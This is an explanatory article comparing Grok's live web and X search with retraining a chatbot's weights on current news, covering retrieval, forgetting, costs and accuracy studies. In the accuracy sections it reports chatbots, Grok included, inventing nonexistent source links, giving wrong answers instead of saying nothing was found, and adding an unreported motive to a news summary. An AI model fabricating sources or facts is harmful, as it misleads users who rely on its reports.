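# Grok's live web search and the alternative of updating a chatbot's weights with current information

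## Two ways for a chatbot to know today's news

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which also does business as SpaceXAI. Like ChatGPT and Claude, it runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. What the model can answer on its own depends on the text it was trained on, which stops at some date. For anything newer, Grok searches the web and the social network X when a question arrives, and the model writes its answer from the results. A developer could instead keep training the model on new text, so that the model itself contains the news and doesn't need to search. Researchers have tried many versions of this, mostly on models far smaller than Grok. Much of the difficulty is that training that successfully adds the news also changes other things about the model.

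### One question, two chatbots

Suppose someone types "Who won yesterday's election?" at breakfast.

The searching chatbot starts with the context, which consists of the user's question, the operator's instructions, the date and the earlier turns of the conversation. The model outputs a search request, ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model then predicts an answer with the articles as part of its input. The user gets a name and links to the articles behind it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Grok's search tools are web_search and x_search, which xAI's *Release Notes* list as generally available since October 2025. The model retains nothing from the articles once the conversation ends, and the next person to ask sets off a new search.

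For the retrained chatbot, the work happened overnight. Its developer collected the evening's reports, trained the model on them, tested the result and put the new version online before morning. The question arrives alone and the name comes out, with no lookup and no article in the context. That also means no link. If the early reports got the winner wrong, the searching chatbot can pick up the correction as soon as newspapers print it, while the retrained one repeats the mistake until someone trains it again. (Search fails in its own ways: a badly worded query, a stale page, a joke that somebody posted with a straight face.)

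*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) represents a model's output as $P(X \mid \theta, C)$, the probability of text $X$ given the weights $\theta$ and the context $C$. Searching changes $C$, while retraining changes $\theta$.

### What the weights hold

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places Grok 4.6 in a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means about 1.5 trillion weights. They start out random. In pretraining, which produces a base model, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position in a huge amount of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable.

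A model learns a fact gradually, through repeated exposure during training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the training of OLMo, an open model, at sizes of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. In some runs, a passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each time, the probability of the right words rose, then fell as training moved on to other text. The model retains a fact when these gains accumulate faster than they decay. The gains were largest for sentences that repeated the training text, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for questions that required combining several sentences. A national election easily provides the repetition a model needs, with thousands of reports overnight, but a county court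 ruling might produce only one report.

Researchers also roughly understand how a model retrieves a stored fact. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case, the words "Michael Jordan plays". Attention layers, which move information between words, combine "Michael" and "Jordan" at the position of the second word. Feed-forward layers then supply what training has associated with that name. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) compares these layers to a key-value database, with the name as the key. Another attention step carries the retrieved information to "plays", where it makes "basketball" a likely next word. Real models are messier because they spread each fact over many neurons that are also used for other facts.

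A base model only continues text. Given the election question, it might well continue with four more quiz questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Grok 4.6, according to SpaceXAI, this included supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The model learns to follow instructions, keep a tone and refuse harmful requests largely at this stage, and it probably also learns here to search when a question is about yesterday. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) distinguishes alignment training, which shapes behaviour, from continual learning, which updates knowledge. The two purposes do differ, but unless a developer takes special care, both kinds of training adjust the same weights, so training for one can affect the other.

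### Cutoffs, and what a conversation leaves behind

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. SpaceXAI gives a pretraining cutoff of January 2026 for Grok 4.6, which came out on August 12, 2026, with some data from as late as June in a supplemental stage. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives the same January date for the previous model, so a new release doesn't always have a later pretraining cutoff.

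These cutoff dates are less precise than they look. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced a distinction between the cutoff a developer reports and the effective cutoff for a particular source, such as the tax code. The two can differ widely, partly because a new crawl of the web contains many old pages and partly because developers' attempts to remove duplicates go wrong. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the table in *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists January 2025 as the company's reported cutoff, April 2024 as the model's own answer when asked, and February 2023 and December 2024 as measured breaks in its knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which models have knowledge from up to a few months after their stated cutoff.

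Chatting does not change a model's knowledge cutoff, because producing an answer only reads the weights. Changing them takes a separate training process, which doesn't normally run during a conversation. For example, telling a model that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer. The explainer describes this as good for now, since hostile users could otherwise teach a model to be racist. Most providers also leave a model's weights unchanged after its release date, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

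SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, allows for training on people's conversations with Grok, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs, so a chat in March may affect a later version. It also describes the model as "continuously refined on new data" after June 2026, but gives no method or schedule. The phrase may refer only to work on successive releases, but it could also mean that Grok's weights change between releases.

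Some product features look like weight updates but only change the context. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name has usually fetched a note from a database of saved memories, and one that gives today's date correctly has usually received it in the system prompt, the text an operator places ahead of every conversation. An operator can also use the system prompt to supply news or change the chatbot's behaviour. For example, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, recorded xAI adding a line to Grok 4's system prompt instructing it not to base its responses on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. To distinguish these features from learning in the weights, a tester can remove the added text and ask again. If the chatbot can no longer answer, the weights never held the information.

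### Changing the weights, with a worked example

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on next-word prediction, using newer documents. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026), for example, used only web crawls from after each model's cutoff. Continued pretraining takes much less compute than starting again from random weights.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter adds two thin grids totaling 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original count. The developer can later merge the added weights into the original grid or remove them.

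Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the word probabilities of another, the teacher. The usual measure of the mismatch is the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities agree. Context distillation, a variant useful for news, uses the model with the article in its context as the teacher and the same model without the article as the student.

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier knowledge or skill caused by training on new material. Its size varies a lot between experiments, but a model with three weights is enough to show why it can happen.

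The toy model chooses between two names, Lee and Ortiz. It adds up the weights that apply to a question, and a standard formula (the logistic function) turns the total into a probability for Lee. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a negative total makes Ortiz more likely. One weight, −1, applies to every question about who won an election. A second, also −1, applies only to questions about 2022. A third, 0, applies only to questions about yesterday. For 2022, the total is −2, so the model gives Ortiz, the correct answer, 88%. For yesterday, the total is −1, so it gives Lee, who won, 27%.

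Now train on "Lee won yesterday's election". A gradient step moves each weight that took part by the learning rate (here 1) times the error. The error is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, so the shared weight goes from −1 to −0.27 and the weight for yesterday goes from 0 to 0.73. Lee's total for yesterday is now 0.46. But the total for 2022 has moved as well, from −2 to −1.27, because it includes the shared weight. Further steps continue the pattern:

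| Training steps on the new fact | Lee, yesterday (correct) | Ortiz, 2022 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 88% |
| 1 | 61% | 78% |
| 2 | 77% | 71% |
| 4 | 88% | 62% |

The training text did not mention 2022. By the time the model is as confident in Lee as it used to be in Ortiz, its confidence in the old answer has fallen by 26 points.

The general rule has the same shape. For a step of training on question $x$ with answer $y$, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the change in the model's log-probabilities on some other question $x'$ as approximately

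$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal{G}$ represents the error on the trained question, $\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities adding up to one, and $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the two questions depend on the weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis built around this decomposition, calls $\mathcal{K}$ the similarity term. In the toy model the similarity is 1 because the two questions share one weight. With no shared weight it would be 0, and Ortiz's probability would have stayed at 88%. Sharing weights is also useful, because it lets a model apply something learned from one sentence to a differently worded question.

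The common remedy is to mix old material into the new, which is called rehearsal or replay. After the first step above, one step of training on the 2022 question brings Ortiz back up from 78% to 85% but lowers Lee from 61% to 56%. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes rehearsal as simple, widely used and often effective. But it requires some idea of which old material is at risk, and nobody can list every question that overlaps with last night's news in a model with a trillion weights.

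### Five requirements

For retraining to stand in for search, an update would have to meet five requirements.

1. Learn the new fact. With no article in the context, and with the question in words that no training article used, the model names the winner.
2. Use it in reasoning. Who will appoint the next finance minister? Which office did Lee just win? The last question is less trivial than it looks. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) lists, among the limits of knowledge in weights, that models trained on "A is B" do not automatically answer "B is A", and that injected knowledge competes with what pretraining put there.
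3. Keep old knowledge. The fair test puts the same questions to the model before and after. Öncel and colleagues count acquisition (wrong before, right after) and forgetting (right before, wrong after) separately. An overall score can hide a good deal of the second behind the first.
4. Keep trained behaviour. The updated model still follows instructions, refuses what it refused yesterday, and searches or admits ignorance when it should.
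5. Be open to checking and reversal. Someone can find out before release what the update changed, and can take a fact out again if it proves false.

Search meets the third requirement because the weights do not change, and it mostly meets the fourth, although text from a web page can still influence an answer. It also does well on the fifth because an operator can read the page that misled the model and block it. Xu and colleagues, who argue for more learning in the weights, concede that external stores are reversible and auditable and were "the right choice to ship". Memory in weights is often less transparent and harder to edit safely, according to the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026). How well search meets the first two requirements depends on the pages it finds and how well the model reads them.

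### What updated weights could offer

The most interesting advantage of updating the weights is background knowledge. A model writes its search queries from what its weights and context already hold. Suppose a user asks whether to renew a residence permit now or wait until spring, and the winner of last week's election campaigned on changing the permit rules. A model without that news may search for current fees and processing times, find accurate pages, and miss the possible rule change. A model with the election in its weights might connect it to the user's question. Xu and colleagues compare external memory to a diary, which helps only if its owner thinks to open it, whereas a lesson the owner has absorbed is available everywhere.

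They also offer a theorem. Take $k$ concepts that a system must combine in pairs, and suppose that the unchanged model, given stored examples, gets at most a share $\bar{\alpha}$ of unseen pairs right. To reach an overall accuracy of $1-\delta$, a system that only retrieves must then store at least

$$\frac{1-\delta-\bar{\alpha}}{1-\bar{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

examples. With 100 concepts, 60% accuracy on unseen pairs and a target of 90%, that is about 3,700 of the 4,950 possible pairs. A model that learns the underlying rule in its weights may need far fewer. The catch is the assumption about $\bar{\alpha}$. If the model can already combine the retrieved facts well enough, the bound says nothing, and Xu and colleagues are explicit about this. It probably says little about election news, where the rules for combining facts (the winner appoints the cabinet) are old and already in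 the weights. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their proposal on a frontier model with equal computing budgets. So the case for background knowledge is plausible and largely untested, and it has a cheap rival: an operator could put a page of headlines in every system prompt.

APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, reports that Grok takes about 12 seconds to search the web and about 45 to search X. These times are APIYI's own measurements and vary with the task, but a chatbot answering from its weights would avoid the wait for a search.

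Retrieved pages also take up context, and the system must supply them again for every query, as *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out. If a search adds 10,000 tokens and a million people ask about the election, the model processes 10 billion tokens of largely identical news. Training on the news once would replace that repeated processing. Context space is less scarce than it was: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, already an old model, could take in roughly 2 million tokens, which Transformer equates to about 25 novels. The saving from training is in repeated processing, and it depends on people asking about the news. Most of what happened last night will never come up in a conversation, but an overnight training run would process it anyway. The developer would also have to keep the articles, because what training writes into one model's weights does not carry over to a new model. *Toward Knowledge-Centric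 AI* notes that the new model has to learn it again from the original records.

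## Grok: searching the web and X when a question arrives

SpaceX bought xAI, Grok's developer, in February 2026, and the business became SpaceXAI on July 6, as Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported. On October 4, Elon Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI, because President Trump wants people to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). The service through which other companies' programs send questions to Grok is still called the "xAI API". Its documentation is the best public account of how Grok searches.

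### The search loop

A developer who sends Grok a question also lists the tools it may use. SpaceXSI's *Tools Overview* describes a search that can take several rounds. At the start and after each batch of results, the model outputs either a tool call (its search request) or a final answer, with citations where they apply. The developer can cap the number of rounds.

The tool for X contains four functions, which SpaceXSI's *X Search* lists:

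- Keyword search finds posts containing particular words and sorts them by popularity or date.
- Semantic search finds posts by meaning, so it could turn up a post congratulating Lee that never uses the word "election".
- User search finds accounts by name or description, such as that of the electoral commission.
- Thread fetch retrieves one post together with the posts it answers and the replies to it, which is often where a correction appears.

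If a user asks about yesterday's election, Grok might look up the election commission's X account, search for its latest posts, and then fetch a thread in which someone disputes the count. The steps could also be quite different, because the model writes its own queries and results vary from run to run.

Developers can limit the search to as many as 20 accounts, or exclude that many, and can set a range of dates. Thread fetches ignore these filters, so a reply from an excluded account can presumably still end up in the context. If a developer writes a date in the wrong format, the software ignores it, so a search meant for last night may cover any period. Still, the filters give developers control that weights don't. A developer can ask for an answer based only on what the electoral commission posted on Tuesday, whereas a model trained on Tuesday's news has no comparable setting for leaving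 out everyone else's posts.

### What a search costs

SpaceXSI charges developers $5 per thousand posts fetched and $10 per thousand user profiles. A post returned by two searches counts twice. In the documentation's sample usage record, two X searches fetched 44 posts and 3 profiles. The posts cost 44 × $0.005 = $0.22 and the profiles 3 × $0.01 = $0.03, so the request costs $0.25 before any charge for tokens.

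That is a high price for one question, and it is recent. Feedbagel's *xAI Grok Model Pricing and Tool Costs Documentation*, a third-party summary, lists an earlier price of $5 per thousand X search calls, so the same two searches would have cost one cent. Web search still costs $5 per thousand calls, according to SpaceXSI's *Pricing*. The new X prices match those listed in X's developer documentation for reading posts and profiles directly, so they probably reflect the price of X's data more than the cost of running a search. Limiting the search lowers the cost. In another of SpaceXSI's examples, limited to one account, one month and two rounds, Grok fetched 19 posts for 9.5 cents.

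Tokens cost extra, at $2 per million input tokens for Grok 4.7, the current flagship. In the earlier example of a million election questions, each with 10,000 tokens of search results, that adds $20,000. If every question fetched as much from X as the sample record did, it would add another $250,000. These are list prices for outside developers, and SpaceXSI's own costs for running the Grok app are probably much lower.

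Repeated searching therefore costs enough to be worth avoiding, but a company could avoid it without retraining by running the search once and giving every user the same saved articles. SpaceXSI charges $0.50 per million input tokens when it reads them from a cache instead of recomputing them, so starting a million conversations with the same 10,000 tokens would cost about $5,000. Any saving from putting the news in the weights has to be measured against that figure, at least for questions that many people ask.

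### Two statements about what Grok knows

For part of 2025, xAI gave Grok an instruction that seems to contradict this design. The Grok 3 system prompt that the company published in May 2025 includes the line "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt*, dated April 23, 2025, has nearly the same wording. The line also appears in a copy of Grok 4's prompt that Willison posted on GitHub that July.

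In its developer documentation, however, SpaceXSI states that Grok has "no knowledge of current events" beyond its training data and that developers who want current information must turn on the search tools.

Read charitably, the line about continuously updated knowledge describes the model and the search tools together, as users of the Grok app meet them, and that combination does have continuously updated information. But the published template doesn't quite fit this reading, because it includes the line whether or not search is on. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese article on the release, gives the full text, which shows that software assembles the prompt from parts, some of which depend on settings. The line about searching the web and X "if needed" is included only when search is on. With search off, Grok 3 would thus have received the current date and an assurance that its knowledge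 had no strict cutoff, but no means of looking anything up.

The assurance doesn't alter the weights. At most it changes how the model describes itself, and it could plausibly do harm, because a model with that text in its context may be less likely to answer "I don't know, that happened after my training". For the same reason, a chatbot's statement of its own cutoff is unreliable, since the model may just be repeating its prompt.

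It is unclear whether SpaceXSI still uses the line, since the copies above are all from 2025 and several models have come out since. The company's published prompts also don't reliably match the ones in use. In July 2025, Willison pointed out that staff updated the public collection by hand, and that it had never included a passage xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that month.

### Cutoffs from Grok 3 to Grok 4.7

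The documented cutoffs stay the same for a while and then jump, which does not look like continuous updating. For the older models, the dates come from secondary sources: Glama's *Frequently Asked Questions* (a third-party copy of answers about the API) and Vercel's *Grok 4.3* (a page from a company that resells access to models).

| Model | Documented cutoff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | Glama |
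| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Glama |
| Grok 4.3 | December 2025 | Vercel |
| Grok 4.5 | January 2026 | SpaceXAI's model card |
| Grok 4.6 | January 2026, with some data to June | SpaceXAI's model card |
| Grok 4.7 | May 2026 | SpaceXSI |

When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, its cutoff was already more than seven months old. Grok 4.7 was in service by September 21, 2026, with a cutoff about four months earlier. The gap has narrowed, but without search Grok 4.7 would still have no information about an election held in August 2026.

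SpaceXSI also sells some models as dated releases, such as grok-4.20-0309, and promises that a dated name refers to one specific release that "will not be updated". A name without a date points to the latest stable version, so a developer who uses one can be switched to a different finished model, with different weights, without changing any code. The documentation doesn't describe a model that learns from news while in service.

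That promise covers only the dated names. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* and warn that companies can change weights, search indexes, ranking or safety filters without changing a model's name. An outsider who notices different answers usually can't tell which of these changes caused them.

### Weekly learning and monthly models

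Musk has made two claims that seem to describe frequent weight updates. The first concerns Grok 4.20, which went into public beta on February 17, 2026. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a retailer's blog, describes a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model every week based on real-world use, and attributes to Musk the statement that "major upgrades are still landing every week". The post is a weak source for how a company trains its models, but it gives one concrete example, a second beta on March 3 with five targeted improvements, including a fix for "capability hallucination", which presumably means that Grok claimed abilities it didn't have.

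"Learning every week" could describe several processes. Engineers might rewrite the system prompt, improve the search software, or run more post-training on conversations that users rated badly. They might also continue pretraining on the week's documents, which is the only one of these designed to put news into the weights. The March fix looks like a change in behaviour, and "real-world use" suggests that the new data was conversations, which contain news only when somebody brings it up. So if the weekly claim is accurate, I think it refers to frequent repairs to the assistant.

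The second claim came shortly before Grok 4.5's public release. In *Musk unveils Grok 4.5 beta at SpaceX, Tesla*, the aggregator AskFuzz relayed an NDTV Profit report that Musk said the company planned to release "completely-trained-from-scratch" models every month for the rest of the year. Training from scratch is the most expensive way to update a model, but it avoids forgetting because there is no earlier knowledge for the new training to damage.

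The releases have roughly kept to the schedule. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on July 8, Grok 4.6 followed on August 12, and Grok 4.7 was in the documentation by September 21. It is much less certain that each was trained from random weights. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes a longer training run for Grok 4.6, with an AI-generated dataset meant to improve reasoning, and reports that the company used Grok 4.5 in the fine-tuning that followed. That would fit either a new model or more training of an old one. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 share a January cutoff, so I lean towards a common base, though the company could also have trained both from scratch on the same web pages.

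Even if the monthly claim is completely true, the newest model would be out of date by the time between its last training document and its release, plus up to another month before its successor arrived. With a lag of four months, as for Grok 4.7, the latest news in the weights would always be between four and five months old. Releasing models more often would not shorten that lag, because the company would still have to speed up data collection, training, post-training and safety testing.

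News is also not the main kind of new data that Musk has promoted. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that he told SpaceX employees in August that they would be Grok's "parents", since the model trains on company data. Nothing in SpaceXSI's documentation describes adding each day's news to the weights, and the statement about current events implies that this doesn't happen. Anybody with API access could easily check by turning off search and asking Grok about twenty events from the past week.

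### How often the answers are right

The best-known test of Grok's sources is out of date, but people still cite its results. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked them to name each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong overall. Perplexity, the best of them, got 37% wrong. Grok 3, then in beta, got 94% wrong, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages.

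The 94% figure measures how often Grok 3 failed to trace a passage back to its source, not how often its statements about the news were false. Few people ask a chatbot to do this, and the researchers ran each query only once. Still, the test shows that a chatbot with live search could fail badly at something an ordinary search engine did easily, and that it would usually give a wrong answer rather than say it had found nothing.

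Suzgun and colleagues ran what I think is the most informative 2026 test of chatbots on very recent news. On each of 14 days in February, they wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting by each of six regional BBC services, 2,100 in all. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the questions asked for details specific to an article, such as an exact figure, a named source or a time. Grok 4 got 95.0% right, just behind the leader, Gemini 3 Flash, at 95.6%. The events were hours old and Grok 4's training cutoff was more than a year earlier, so its weights alone can't have supplied most of those answers.

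The multiple-choice format raised the scores, though. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%, and the options also hinted at what to search for. When the researchers removed them, accuracy fell by 11–13% according to the paper's abstract, or by 16–17% in a single-day check described in its limitations section. If Grok 4 lost about as much as the others, it would score around 80% on open questions. Suzgun and colleagues add that the BBC is well indexed and trusted, so results for smaller outlets would probably be worse. The chatbots also did markedly worse on news in Hindi and on questions with a slightly false premise.

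*NewsBench* (2026) reports a much worse figure for Grok. It tested four chatbots on 3,135 prompts, with web search available and an instruction to say when they were uncertain. Grok 4.3 had the lowest share of answers that passed the check for factual accuracy, at 57.1%, compared with 91.1% for ChatGPT. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* covers what appears to be the same test, by the startup Forum AI, and reports that nearly 52% of Grok's answers about elections contained an error.

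Grok's scores of 95% on multiple-choice questions and 57% on written answers are largely compatible, because a multiple-choice question tests one fact, whereas a single false claim can make a whole written answer count as wrong. If an answer makes ten separate claims, and each is independently right 95% of the time, the whole answer is free of errors only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time. This can't be the full explanation, because ChatGPT did far better under the same standard. The two tests also used different versions of Grok and different questions, and Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, whose mistakes would affect the scores. I'd put more weight on the ranking than on the exact percentage.

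The 95% is more relevant than the 57% to the choice between searching and retraining. It shows that search can supply a specific fact within hours of publication, which overnight training would have to match. The 57% partly measures how well a model writes a long answer without adding anything false, and updating the weights wouldn't obviously fix that.

### Not searching, searching badly and reading badly

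An accuracy score doesn't reveal where an answer went wrong, and the remedy depends on that.

Nothing forces the model to search, so it sometimes answers directly from weights that are months old. This is the easiest failure to detect, because the API reports how many searches each request ran, and a count of zero on a question about yesterday shows that the model didn't look for current information. A dead link is a weaker clue. Addresses returned by a search normally lead somewhere, so one that never existed probably came from the model's own word prediction. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu. Badacze alarmują* reported a study in which Just Facts, a research organisation, put 100 leading questions to each of four paid chatbots. Of the 419 sources the chatbots cited, 104 were pages that did not exist. The researchers judged only 32% of Grok's sources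 valid, the lowest share of the four. With around 100 sources per chatbot, that figure could easily be off by nine points, but invented addresses clearly continued after Grok 3.

An operator can require a search for any question about recent events, which adds some delay and a fee. Occasionally, though, it is better not to search. After the July 2025 incident, Willison recorded a new instruction for Grok to avoid searching when people ask about its identity or preferences, on the grounds that outside sources on that subject can't be trusted.

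In other cases the model searches and finds poor material. Suzgun and colleagues observed that chatbots often answered questions about Hindi news using English-language sources, which might not contain the detail needed. (They ran the queries from American internet addresses, which may have made this worse.) In Forum AI's test, Grok cited state-owned media in 44% of its answers on foreign policy. This is sometimes reasonable, since Chinese state media are a good source for what the Chinese government claims, but a reader would want to know. Training wouldn't solve this problem, because someone would still have to choose which of last night's reports to train on, for every topic at once and before knowing what anybody would ask. With search, sources can be chosen after the question is known.

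The last possibility is that the model finds good sources and gets them wrong. The clearest evidence comes from NewsBench, though it concerns Claude rather than Grok. Claude had the best sources of the four chatbots, with an average quality score of 81.5, but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, found the same problem when he asked seven chatbots for the day's top five stories in Québec, every day for a month. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) reports that only 311 of the 839 links he collected led to an article, and only 142 of those articles matched what the chatbot had written about them. In one case, Grok summarised the story of a missing toddler who had been found alive, and added a motive for the mother's actions that no outlet had reported. Roy could establish this by comparing the summary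 with published coverage. If the invention had come from a model's weights, with no article attached, he would have had to find that coverage himself.

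## Continued pretraining on newer web pages

Continued pretraining is the simplest way to put recent events into a model's weights, because nobody has to choose facts or write questions about them. In tests on models of up to about 10 billion parameters, it made most of them somewhat better at answering questions about recent events, but a large part of the improvement seems to have little to do with having read about those events.

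### How an update works

The developer first collects pages dated after the model's cutoff. Researchers usually take them from Common Crawl, an open archive that has been copying web pages since 2007 and releases a new snapshot roughly every month. A snapshot's date is the date of the crawler's visit, and many of the pages in it are much older. In the snapshots that Öncel and colleagues used, 30–40% of the addresses were new to the archive. The rest had been crawled before, and their pages may or may not have changed since.

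The developer then filters the pages. Software discards junk and near-duplicates, and often grades the rest for quality. Öncel and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a collection that favours educational pages over commercial and entertainment ones. Such a filter is sensible for general training, but it may well give a low score to a three-paragraph report of an election result.

Next the developer adds replay by mixing older text in with the new. The right amount depends on how much the new text differs from the old. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) used 5% old text when they continued training an English model on another English collection, and 25% when they continued training it on German.

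The developer also has to choose a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In ordinary pretraining, the rate climbs to a peak and then falls to a small value. If the developer continues training at that small value, the model learns little from the new pages. Developers usually raise the rate again and then lower it a second time, which *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) calls re-warming. A higher second peak helps the model learn the new text but makes it forget more of the old.

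Using re-warming and replay together, Ibrahim and colleagues matched the next-word prediction and average benchmark scores of models retrained from scratch on the old and new text combined, at 405 million and 10 billion parameters. Each batch of new text contained at least 100 billion tokens, far more than one night's news. Commercial developers use the same method. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek continued training its DeepSeek-V2 model on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay, and the model got much better at writing code while keeping most of its language ability.

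After training, researchers test the updated model on dated questions. Öncel and colleagues used Daily Oracle, a benchmark that automatically generates true/false and four-option multiple-choice questions from each day's news. Because every question has a date, testers can compare the updated model with the original separately on events before and after a model's cutoff.

### Six models, sixteen months of pages

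Öncel and colleagues updated six open base models (two OLMo2, three Llama and one Gemma 3) with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new pages came from crawls between March 2024 and June 2025 (starting in August 2024 for Gemma, which has a later cutoff). They tried a strictly filtered set of 6 billion tokens and a looser one of 40 billion. For the five models with a December 2023 cutoff, the test had about 9,700 questions on events after the cutoff and 25,000 on earlier ones.

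The main metric was Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. An answer's F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of questions with that answer that it gets right. Macro-F1 penalises a model for favouring one answer. On a balanced set of true/false questions, a model that always replies "true" gets 50% accuracy but a Macro-F1 of 0.33.

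Macro-F1 rose by an average of 0.043 on events after the cutoff. Five of the six models improved, with gains ranging from 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.09 for OLMo2-7B, while the smallest Llama lost 0.01. The average also rose by 0.027 on events before the cutoff. Both changes are statistically significant (p = 0.031 and 0.034), though the evidence from six models isn't overwhelming. Repeating the training of two of the models changed scores by up to 0.015, so the smaller individual gains could be noise.

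General ability hardly changed. Each updated model's average score across thirteen standard benchmarks, including tests of science, commonsense and arithmetic, stayed within 0.01 of the original's. Some individual scores changed more. OLMo2-7B, which gained the most on the news questions, fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.92 to 0.88 on basic arithmetic.

More text didn't help much. Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B scored the same with 40 billion tokens as with 6 billion, and OLMo2-1B rose only from 0.49 to 0.51. Training Gemma on the small slice seven times didn't raise its score either, and in the two models whose progress Öncel and colleagues tracked, scores levelled off within the first third of the run. This favors short, frequent updates. It also suggests that the models weren't steadily learning the thousands of individual facts in those pages, since more training text should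 then have kept raising their scores. Methods that do teach individual facts usually restate each one many times, but most facts in an ordinary web crawl aren't restated that often.

The gains were larger in models that had received less pretraining for their size. OLMo2-7B had about 555 training tokens per parameter, while the Llama that got worse had about 7,260. If this pattern held at Grok's size, it would be encouraging, because a model with 1.5 trillion weights would need more than 800 trillion training tokens to reach even OLMo2-7B's ratio. But the correlation across six models isn't significant (p ≈ 0.16), Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit the pattern, and nobody has tested it on a model near that size.

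### Choosing a learning rate

Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma at nine learning rates and found that the best rate for news was not the best for general benchmarks. The news score peaked at 0.00003 and fell back to roughly the original model's level at 0.0003, where the average on general benchmarks was still rising. That average is a poor guide, because most of the rise came from two tests, SciQ and BoolQ, on which the original Gemma had done surprisingly badly, and arithmetic fell from 0.55 to 0.47 at the same rate.

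The recommended learning rate for developers who mainly want current facts is around 0.00003, but it probably doesn't transfer to other models. OLMo2-1B's overall Macro-F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.50 at a rate of 0.000001, but fell to 0.44 at 0.000026, close to the recommended rate. A developer would therefore have to search for the right rate on each new model, and if the model is as expensive to train as Grok, even a few trial runs would cost a lot.

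### How an average can rise while answers get worse

At the rates Öncel and colleagues report for OLMo2-1B, the original model would correctly answer about 540 of 1,000 true/false questions about events after the cutoff. The update would correct 215 wrong answers but make 167 right answers wrong, for a total of 588 right. Accuracy would rise by almost five points, even though the model would now get nearly a third of the questions it used to answer correctly wrong.

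Öncel and colleagues found the same pattern across 191 pairs of gains and losses from different models, learning rates and amounts of data. Settings that gained more answers also lost more, at a rate of about 0.6 lost for each extra one gained. Gains were larger than losses in 82% of cases, which is why the averages look good. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses.

They attribute the losses to facts sharing weights, as in the toy model with Lee and Ortiz, and this is probably part of the cause. But guessing could explain many of the flips on true/false questions. If a model's answers before and after training are independent coin tosses, 25% of them will go from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong. OLMo2-1B started at 54%, barely better than chance, so many of its 167 lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Multiple-choice answers, which are harder to guess, generally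 flipped less. On new events, 6.2% of Gemma's answers went from wrong to right and 1.5% from right to wrong.

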